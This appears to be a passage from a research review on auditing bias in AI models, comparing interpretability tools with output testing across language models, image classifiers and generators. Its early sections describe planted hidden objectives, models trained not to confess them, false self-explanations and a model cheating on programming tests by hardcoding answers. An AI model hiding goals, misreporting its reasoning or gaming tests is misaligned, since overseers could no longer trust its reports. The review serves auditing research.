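The replication gives better evidence for looking inside. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way, and both of these sampling methods almost never revealed the objective. They then examined the 20 SAE features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active when the model quoted a country's population unnecessarily, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents describing the biases, which the SAE had not been trained on.

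However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the objective. The individual biases were also visible in the outputs. For example, the model wrote that July has "31.0 days", and anyone counting odd decimals or film recommendations could have found these biases. The feature added some evidence that they had a common cause.

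More effort greatly improved results in a later version of the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. A comparison between two kinds of audit could therefore show a large difference just because one was given more attempts.

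### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

Newer benchmarks repeat the game on many models so that researchers can compare tools. Tools that examine outputs did best in AuditBench. Gradient methods did best in Pando, except when the model explained itself truthfully. SAEs gave no reliable advantage in either benchmark.

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts:

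- 58.0% when the target model continued raw text outside the chat format
- 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages
- 51.6% when the helper chose the opening words of its replies

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any type of model, but the SAE tool covered only 50 general prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that appears in particular contexts. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because the agent's 25,000-token limit did not count the output of its tools, including all the text from the helper's prompts. Without the helper, the same three output methods did no better than ordinary chat.

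The agent also had trouble using what the SAE found. For a model that cheats on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE helped more with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With two of the output tools with a helper model, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so even here the SAE was not necessary.

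The results depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Raw text completion did especially well on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, perhaps because those models could reproduce such documents. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Pando is closer to a test for biased decisions, and it keeps the number of queries equal. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. The decisions followed a hidden rule that used one to four of these. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others learned to give false explanations based on irrelevant information. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows its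 accuracy.

| What the auditor received | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and gradient scores (RelP method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and named SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The gradient scores helped because they showed which information affected the decision. The SAE scores were no better than chance at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant information. This fits the earlier evidence that attribution predicts the effects of edits better than association does.

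Gradients gave the auditor an advantage of about 10 points when it saw only three decisions and no truthful explanation, and the advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. Looking inside is therefore most useful when few outputs are available. The auditor also received random inputs, whereas a real output auditor can choose them. Paired edits like those in *Biases in the Blind Spot* would test directly whether a piece of information affects the decision. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues recommend letting the auditor choose its inputs.

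Planted behaviours may also be easier to find inside a model than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each version showed its habit about equally often. The success of internal tools still varied widely between versions. Habits were often harder to find when the model learned them during a normal stage of training rather than in an extra stage afterwards. Real biases usually come from ordinary training, so benchmarks with planted behaviours may overestimate how well internal tools would find them. SAEs produced so little valid signal in this experiment that the researchers left them out of the main results.

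### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours in models' responses to real users' prompts instead of planting them. In one case, misleading input names caused most of Gemma 3 27B's errors in reading a short program that picks a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

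This method supplies known answers without special training. The researchers gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an SAE or one of two other tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved accuracy on Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, and two other AI predictors gave similar results.

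The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The test excluded steering and ablation because they could come close to giving the answer directly. It also began with behaviours that output sampling had already found, so it measured how well the tools explain known behaviours, not whether they discover new ones.

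In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied discovery more directly by looking for unexpected differences between models. An improved method based on a language model found these differences about as well as one based on an SAE, and usually gave more general descriptions of them. Neither result rules out biases that only an SAE would find, but they give little reason to expect many.

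### Known answers in image classifiers and datasets

Researchers have also tested internal methods on image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. A common test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and many classifiers trained on it learn to rely on the background.

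Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for such shortcuts without labels for the bias. Their method has four steps:

1. Break the classifier's activations on small patches of images into a few concepts, using nonnegative matrix factorization, which represents each activation as a sum of parts without subtracting any.
2. Collect images that the classifier got wrong. For the waterbird class, a false negative is a waterbird labelled as a landbird, and a false positive is the reverse.
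3. Change the activations $a$ of each image slightly in the direction that would correct the error, $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$, where $L$ is the classification loss and $d$ the step size.
4. Score each concept by how often this correction switches it on in false negatives and off in false positives:

$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}).$$

$E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of false negatives in which the concept switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the reverse for false positives. A waterbird over land already has the body of a waterbird, so the correction tends to add "sea". If it adds "sea" to 70% of false negatives and removes "sea" from 50% of false positives, the score is 0.60. The researchers treat concepts above 0.55 as biased.

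These concepts were tested by suppressing them while the classifier ran. The table gives accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often, such as waterbirds over land. In the CelebA test, the classifier is trained to identify blond hair but learns to rely on gender. In the coloured digits test, each digit usually has its own colour.

| Test | Before | Found concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
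|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

Accuracy rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA but fell on the digits, probably because the same concepts mixed colour and shape. On CelebA, the concepts mostly captured local details such as hair length and makeup, and none correlated strongly with gender. An auditor could therefore reduce this bias without identifying gender as the attribute behind it.

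The method also missed one planted bias. Nines were usually grey in the training data, but no run found a concept for grey, whichever audit images the researchers used. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated grey as a default and did not encode it strongly. If image generators also encode their dominant attributes weakly, an internal search could miss the most common skews. Counting outputs would easily find these skews if somebody thought to count the attribute.

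*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) applies an SAE to CLIP activations to audit the images in a dataset instead of a model trained on them. To decide whether a concept is essential to a class, the method hides the part of the image where the concept appears, then shows only that part, and measures how well each version matches the class name. Hiding a sea turtle's shell should weaken the match much more than hiding the beach. A nonessential concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for such concepts.

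ConceptScope detected the known background bias in Waterbirds and found other biases that nobody had labelled. For example, about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Such imbalances could help explain a generator's skew, but a model doesn't always reproduce the proportions in its training data. Neither this test nor the classifier tests gave an output auditor the same task, so they show that internal methods can find some biases but don't show whether output tests would miss them.

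### The missing comparison on image generators

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a skew in an image generator and compares how well auditors find it by inspecting the model's internals or by testing its outputs, with equal effort spent on each. The question therefore remains open for image generators, and results from language models and classifiers are only indirect evidence.

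*BiasMap* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion's internals reveal biases that output tests miss completely. It compares attention maps, which show where each word of the prompt influences the picture, and finds that the regions for "nurse" and for gender words overlap heavily. But even an unbiased model should show some overlap, because both words describe the same person in the picture. It is also unclear whether a model has a generative bias at all if its outputs are balanced despite an internal association.

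*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) combines output tests with looking inside the model. It searches for prompts that produce mostly men or mostly women, and on two newer generators it guides the search with a gender classifier that reads the generator's activations. This could uncover skews that a fixed list of prompts would miss. However, someone has to choose gender as the attribute to test in advance, and without a planted bias there is no way to know how many skewed prompts the search missed.

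The closest comparison so far is between RAIGen and grouping finished images by similarity, but nobody knew the full list of rare attributes either method should have found. A direct test could train a generator to make, say, 95% of bakers left-handed, then give both kinds of auditor the same images, computing time and number of guesses. Repeating the test with several skews and training methods would show whether the result depended on how the researchers planted the skews.

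### A deployed system is more than its model

An internal audit can also miss a bias by examining the wrong part of the system. Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it, usually without telling the user. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4.

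They wrote 280 prompts about everyday things, such as "a living room". They used each prompt once in English without a country and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, giving 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They measured how much a place changed the revised prompt as one minus the cosine similarity between the revised prompt for that place and the one without a country. The systems' default was closest to the United States, which had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Prompts in Finnish about Finland reached 0.47.

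A large change isn't necessarily a stereotype, since a living room in Finland may well differ from one elsewhere. Urman and colleagues therefore checked whether the same few words recurred regardless of subject. For Finland and Switzerland, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. The revisions added snow and birch trees to Finnish scenes even when the prompt was about politics or advertising, and put pyramids and sphinxes in Egyptian scenes.

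To test whether these words affected the images, the researchers gave original and revised prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 to two open image models that do not revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Only the revised prompts made kangaroos a distinctive feature of the Australian images and pubs a distinctive feature of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models added items such as bindis even with the original prompts.

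This is strong evidence that prompt revision can cause stereotyped images. An audit of the image model's activations on the original prompts would not detect this cause, because revision adds the words before the image model runs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the stereotyping in the commercial systems comes from revision, because it used other image models in their place. It also covered only four English-speaking countries, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland.

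An ordinary output audit that counted kangaroos in the final images could reveal the skew but not whether it came from the prompt revision or the image model. Urman and colleagues could separate the two because the companies' programming interfaces returned the revised prompts. A developer who had only the image counts might retrain the image model even though the revision was the main cause.

### What access each audit needs

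The choice between internal and output audits often depends on what the auditor can obtain.

| Audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Counting outputs, as OpenBias does | Permission to send many prompts and keep the outputs |
| Paired edits, as in *Biases in the Blind Spot* | The same, plus realistic inputs to edit |
| Raw text completion or chosen opening words | Control over the text format, which an ordinary chat window does not give |
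| Tracing prompt revision | The revised prompts as well as the images |
| SAE features of a generator, as in RAIGen | The model's weights, and computing power to train an SAE |
| Gradient method of Vitry and colleagues | The classifier's weights, images with class labels, and enough misclassified examples |
| Dataset audit, as in ConceptScope | The training images and their class labels, but not the trained model |

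Outside auditors of closed systems depend on what the company chooses to reveal. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI's image generator but had to drop it when xAI stopped providing the revised prompts. Developers have all these forms of access to their own systems, so they could run both kinds of audit on the same product and publish which biases each found.

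## Whether corrections hold on realistic tasks

Most of the corrections described so far worked on short prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", or on standard benchmarks. Hospital notes and résumés can run to hundreds of words, many of which hint at a person's race or sex. Two studies from 2025 tested corrections to language models on such documents. A medical study that edited SAE features had little success, while a hiring study that edited internal directions computed from labelled examples removed most of the bias.

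### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used existing SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 16,000 features. They ran the models on discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. For each summary, they recorded every feature's highest strength on any token, then trained a logistic regression on these strengths to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the regression had to rely mostly on other clues.

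In both models, the most predictive feature responded to mentions of African-American ethnicity. Given one Black patient and one white patient, this feature alone could be used to identify the Black patient 63% of the time with the smaller model and 72% with the larger, compared with 50% by guessing. The feature was also active on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). More worryingly, it was active on mentions of cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern. The researchers needed race labels to pick the feature out of the dictionary, but they did not set the search to look for cocaine or prison.

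Many of the features' published names did not suit medical text. One feature in the 2B model was named "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries it responded to heart valve replacements and tube changes. It seems to respond to the replacement of parts in general, which would explain the old name. Another feature, named for highway development, was active on words such as "bypass" and turned out to concern blood flow and access to blood vessels. An auditor who searched the old names for medical concepts would have missed both features. Ahsan and Wallace had Llama 3.1 70B rename each feature based on ten medical passages that activated it and ten that did not.

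To test whether the feature for Black patients affects the model's answers, they strengthened it while the model read 500 accounts of hospital stays. If $z_r$ is the feature's strength and $z_{\max}$ the highest strength of any feature on the same input, the new strength is

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}.$$

The model had to output the patient's race, a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and an explanation. The share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the 2B model and 0.80 in the 9B model. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by only −0.01 and 0.09. A search of the explanations found no mention of race as a reason. In one case, the 2B model's answer changed to "yes", and its explanation listed the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

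These figures probably overstate how much race alone affects the models' answers. The feature also responds to violence and arrests, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as changing the patient's race. Ahsan and Wallace also used 100 other accounts to choose an $\alpha$ that produced many "yes" answers without degrading the text. The comparison with white patients is imperfect too, because the features used for it sat in later layers and responded to any use of the word "white", including "white blood cell". Stating the patient's race in the note is a cleaner test, which the researchers used in their later experiments.

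### From invented patients to real notes

In a simple first test of a correction, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared ablating the single feature with adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Model | No correction | Prompt | Feature ablated |
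|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation lowered the share of Black patients by 34 percentage points on average, and the prompt lowered it by 18. The comparison treats a lower share as better without stating a target, but a share of zero would also be wrong. Black people's share of the general population would not be the right target for gestational hypertension or fibroids, because both conditions are more common among Black patients.

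The harder tests involved a judgement about a particular patient. For three of them, the researchers took real accounts of hospital stays and made two copies of each, one describing the patient as African-American and one as white. The model had to say whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or fibroids. The researchers excluded accounts that already discussed the condition. A fourth test, run on both models, used 100 pairs of cases from Q-Pain, a set of detailed, invented scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication.

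They measured bias in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the logarithm of the odds of "yes". The racial gap is this difference for the Black version of a case minus the same difference for the white version. A gap of 0.51 multiplies the odds by about 1.67, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%.

For the correction, they chose features whose new medical names referred to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model, and set them all to zero.

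| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Reduction in the gap | Change in the yes–no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

The ablation hardly changed the gap, which is a better test than the last column. If the yes–no difference were 5, removing a gap of 0.15 would change it by only 3%, so a small change in that column would not prove failure by itself. Repeating the ablation in five layers did not help either, changing the yes–no difference by at most 3.0%. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. On cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients.

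Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task may depend on one or two race features, whereas in a detailed note information about race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts, so removing it all could damage the model's medical judgement. The result fits Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are more useful for generating hypotheses than for acting on known concepts.

The choice of features may also explain part of the failure. The researchers selected them by name, and ablating any one of them changed the yes–no difference by at most about 0.07. Attribution might have found more influential features, but it does not guarantee an even correction. In Shan and Mueller's task, which was only to label words in a list, ablating race features selected by attribution reduced the racial skew for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

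### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers. They changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles. In this simple setting, the average racial gap was about 2 percentage points or less on all four open models they tested.

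They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap on Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to nearly 12, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 7 to 9 points. When commercial models had to write brief reasoning first, the gaps fell to 4 points or less. The gaps rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

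When sizeable gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

As in the clinical study, the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, without mentioning either in its reasoning. One résumé described about 20 years of mostly military computing work. The model treated the skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but treated the government background as a drawback and rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker.

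### Affine concept editing

The correction in the hiring study is affine concept editing, which moves activations to a neutral point along a chosen direction. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios that stated or implied each person's race and gender. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as people with white- and Black-associated names. They took the difference between the averages, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $u_d$ for each attribute $d$ (race or gender).

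The neutral point is halfway between the two group averages, $r_{d,+}$ and $r_{d,-}$, measured along that direction:

$$b_d = \tfrac12\big(\langle r_{d,+},u_d\rangle + \langle r_{d,-},u_d\rangle\big).$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which here gives a vector's position along $u_d$. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d.$$

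Suppose the average positions along the race direction are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the neutral point is 2. Affine editing moves activations at 3.4 and 0.8 to 2 along this direction. The two then no longer differ along it, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. Ordinary ablation would move both to 0, which is far from where either group normally lies. In early trials, setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Affine editing moves each activation only as far as the neutral point, unlike subtracting the same average difference everywhere, which badly damaged reward models in the SteerRM experiments of Sun and colleagues.

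Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to every token at every layer. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. In the college test, the résumés signalled race only by naming a university. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Names, before | Names, after | College, before | College, after | MMLU |
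|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The correction also worked when the prompt included text from General Motors and a demand for only the best candidates. It reduced all the racial gaps, which had been 2.5 to 5.8 points, to below 1 point. Across all the tests, including those for gender, the average gap after correction was below 2.5 points.

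Some individual gaps are larger than these averages, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After correction, Mistral's racial gap with Meta's text ranged from 3.2 points in favour of white candidates to 1.8 in favour of Black ones, depending on the anti-bias instruction. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. Each comparison used only 222 pairs, so that gap amounts to 12 pairs.

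The college test is the best evidence that the race direction represents more than names. The researchers replaced the demographic signals in the résumés with membership in an alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. The colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, but a direction computed from race in unrelated scenarios removed most of the gap between the two groups, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

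Besides the loss on MMLU, the correction changed how strict some models were. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Removing bias can't fully explain this rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Before correction, the model accepted on average 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates, so closing the gap alone should have produced a rate between those figures. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient with everyone. There was no agreed right decision for each résumé, so the experiment shows more equal treatment but not necessarily better hiring.

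### Why the two results are hard to compare

The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that labelled directions work on realistic tasks and SAE features don't. The hiring study used larger models, edited every layer and moved activations to a midpoint. The clinical study edited one to five layers and set features to zero. Prompting worked fairly well in the clinical study and poorly in the hiring study, so the tasks may have needed different remedies.

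We also learn little about automatic discovery from the hiring study, because its directions came directly from labelled groups. Karvonen and Marks did briefly examine SAE features, using attribution to find those that affected the decision. Models with more race and gender features among the top-ranked features seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

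The closest study to a direct comparison is Tripathy and Buckmann's 2026 mortgage study, which is still a preliminary draft. They used SAEs at four layers of Gemma 3 12B to look for race features, controlling for credit score, income and other application details. None of the features that differed most between Black- and white-associated names had a racial meaning. Yet strong steering along the average difference between the two groups could reverse the model's decisions. Steering along differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. The labelled between-group direction therefore contained information that the SAEs did not isolate, perhaps because it was spread over many features or because dictionaries of 16,000 features were too small. However, the experiment introduced bias into fair decisions rather than correcting an existing bias.

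Removing labelled directions has worked well elsewhere too. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how hints about users change the recommendations they receive, removed race and gender directions from three open models. It reports that on Qwen3-8B this worked up to 9.2 times as well as an instruction to ignore demographics. On a Mistral model, the instruction sometimes made matters worse. Removing the gender direction from that model reduced gender-related recommendations and left race-related ones almost unchanged, so the edit could be quite selective.

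Clinical notes may be difficult for labelled directions as well. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant. Changing one gender word in the prompt altered between 9.7% (gout) and 53.5% (hypertension) of answers, depending on the disease. Among roughly 12,000 answers, two steering methods that learn from labelled pairs corrected only 3 and 19 more errors than they introduced.

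Sakib and colleagues' method tracks how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. Depending on the pattern, it reinforces the early preference, opposes it or leaves the answer alone. It uses no labelled pairs or SAE. On the same notes it had a net gain of 146. Across the full test set, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, so most of the inconsistency remained. None of these methods was affine concept editing, and the main score counted errors of all kinds. Still, the results suggest that the clinical notes may have contributed as much as SAEs to Ahsan and Wallace's failure.

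Like the hiring study, two other papers cast doubt on anti-bias prompts. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), instructions to ignore race and gender only partly reduced the bias, and two models continued to favour Black people. In some cases, a consistent preference for a group became a preference against it. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found two prompt-based corrections ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them, a bias that counting interviews would not reveal.

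The direction of the bias is less consistent than Karvonen and Marks found. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job adverts with inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while adverts that stressed cultural fit led them to disfavour the same candidates. A correction that always pushes in the same direction would reduce one of these biases and worsen the other. Moving activations to a midpoint avoids this problem in principle, although nobody seems to have tested it on both kinds of advert.

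A fair comparison would test feature ablation, affine concept editing and a careful prompt on the same model, notes and résumés. It should also give the two internal methods the same layers and labelled examples.

### When demographic information is relevant

All of these corrections assume that race or sex should not affect the answer, but in medicine they sometimes should. For example, a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant before prescribing a drug. In the medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026), faults therefore include both stereotyping and advice that is unsafe given a patient's sex, pregnancy status or ethnicity. A model that ignored demographics completely could avoid stereotyping but still give unsafe advice.

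Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity, the rule that a model should answer "yes" at the same rate for every group, for a similar reason. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in one group have a disease and 20 of 100 in another. A model that diagnosed exactly 25 in each group would miss at least five patients in the first and wrongly diagnose at least five in the second. Their narrower aim was to keep race from changing the answer when the task is to find evidence in a particular patient's notes. A disease's prevalence in a group may be useful background for a doctor, but it isn't evidence that this patient's notes mention the disease.

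Race is a harder case than pregnancy because it is often a rough substitute for other causes of illness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites reviews warning that race corrections can become embedded in clinical algorithms. Someone who keeps race in a model because it is "clinically relevant" should therefore be able to say which decision it improves, and how.

Legitimate differences also arise outside medicine. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a synagogue choosing an executive director, which US law may allow to consider only Jewish candidates. They built eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set call for treating groups differently, and half for treating them alike. If a model correctly identifies the difference in $A$ of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly sees one in $F$ of the others, its scores are

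$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

DiffAware measures the share of real differences between groups that a model identifies, and CtxtAware measures how well it avoids reporting false ones. A model that identified every real difference but also reported one in half of the remaining questions would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.67 on CtxtAware. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on DiffAware, although it could do very well on an ordinary fairness test. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on ordinary fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures.

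Prompts against bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation began to deny it. Prompts that encouraged attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that asking 47 models to consider equity led some of them to assign patients a race or social background that was not in the case, and a small share of answers became wrong as a result.

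Internal edits carry the same risk. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, ablating one set of race features reduced the model's accuracy at matching names to racial groups by 14.5% but barely reduced its bias. Affine concept editing moves race and gender to a neutral point at every token, so it could also weaken a model's use of a patient's sex where it is medically relevant. The MMLU scores show that general knowledge mostly survived, but they don't measure this effect.

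Since the edit operates only while the model runs, a developer can switch it on for hiring and leave it off for medical advice. A medical system needs more than an on/off setting, because sex is relevant to some medical questions and not others. Developers could test a correction on both kinds of question. If they change the patient's sex in a note about a broken finger, the treatment should stay the same. If they change it in a note about abdominal pain, the advice may need to change because the patient might be pregnant.
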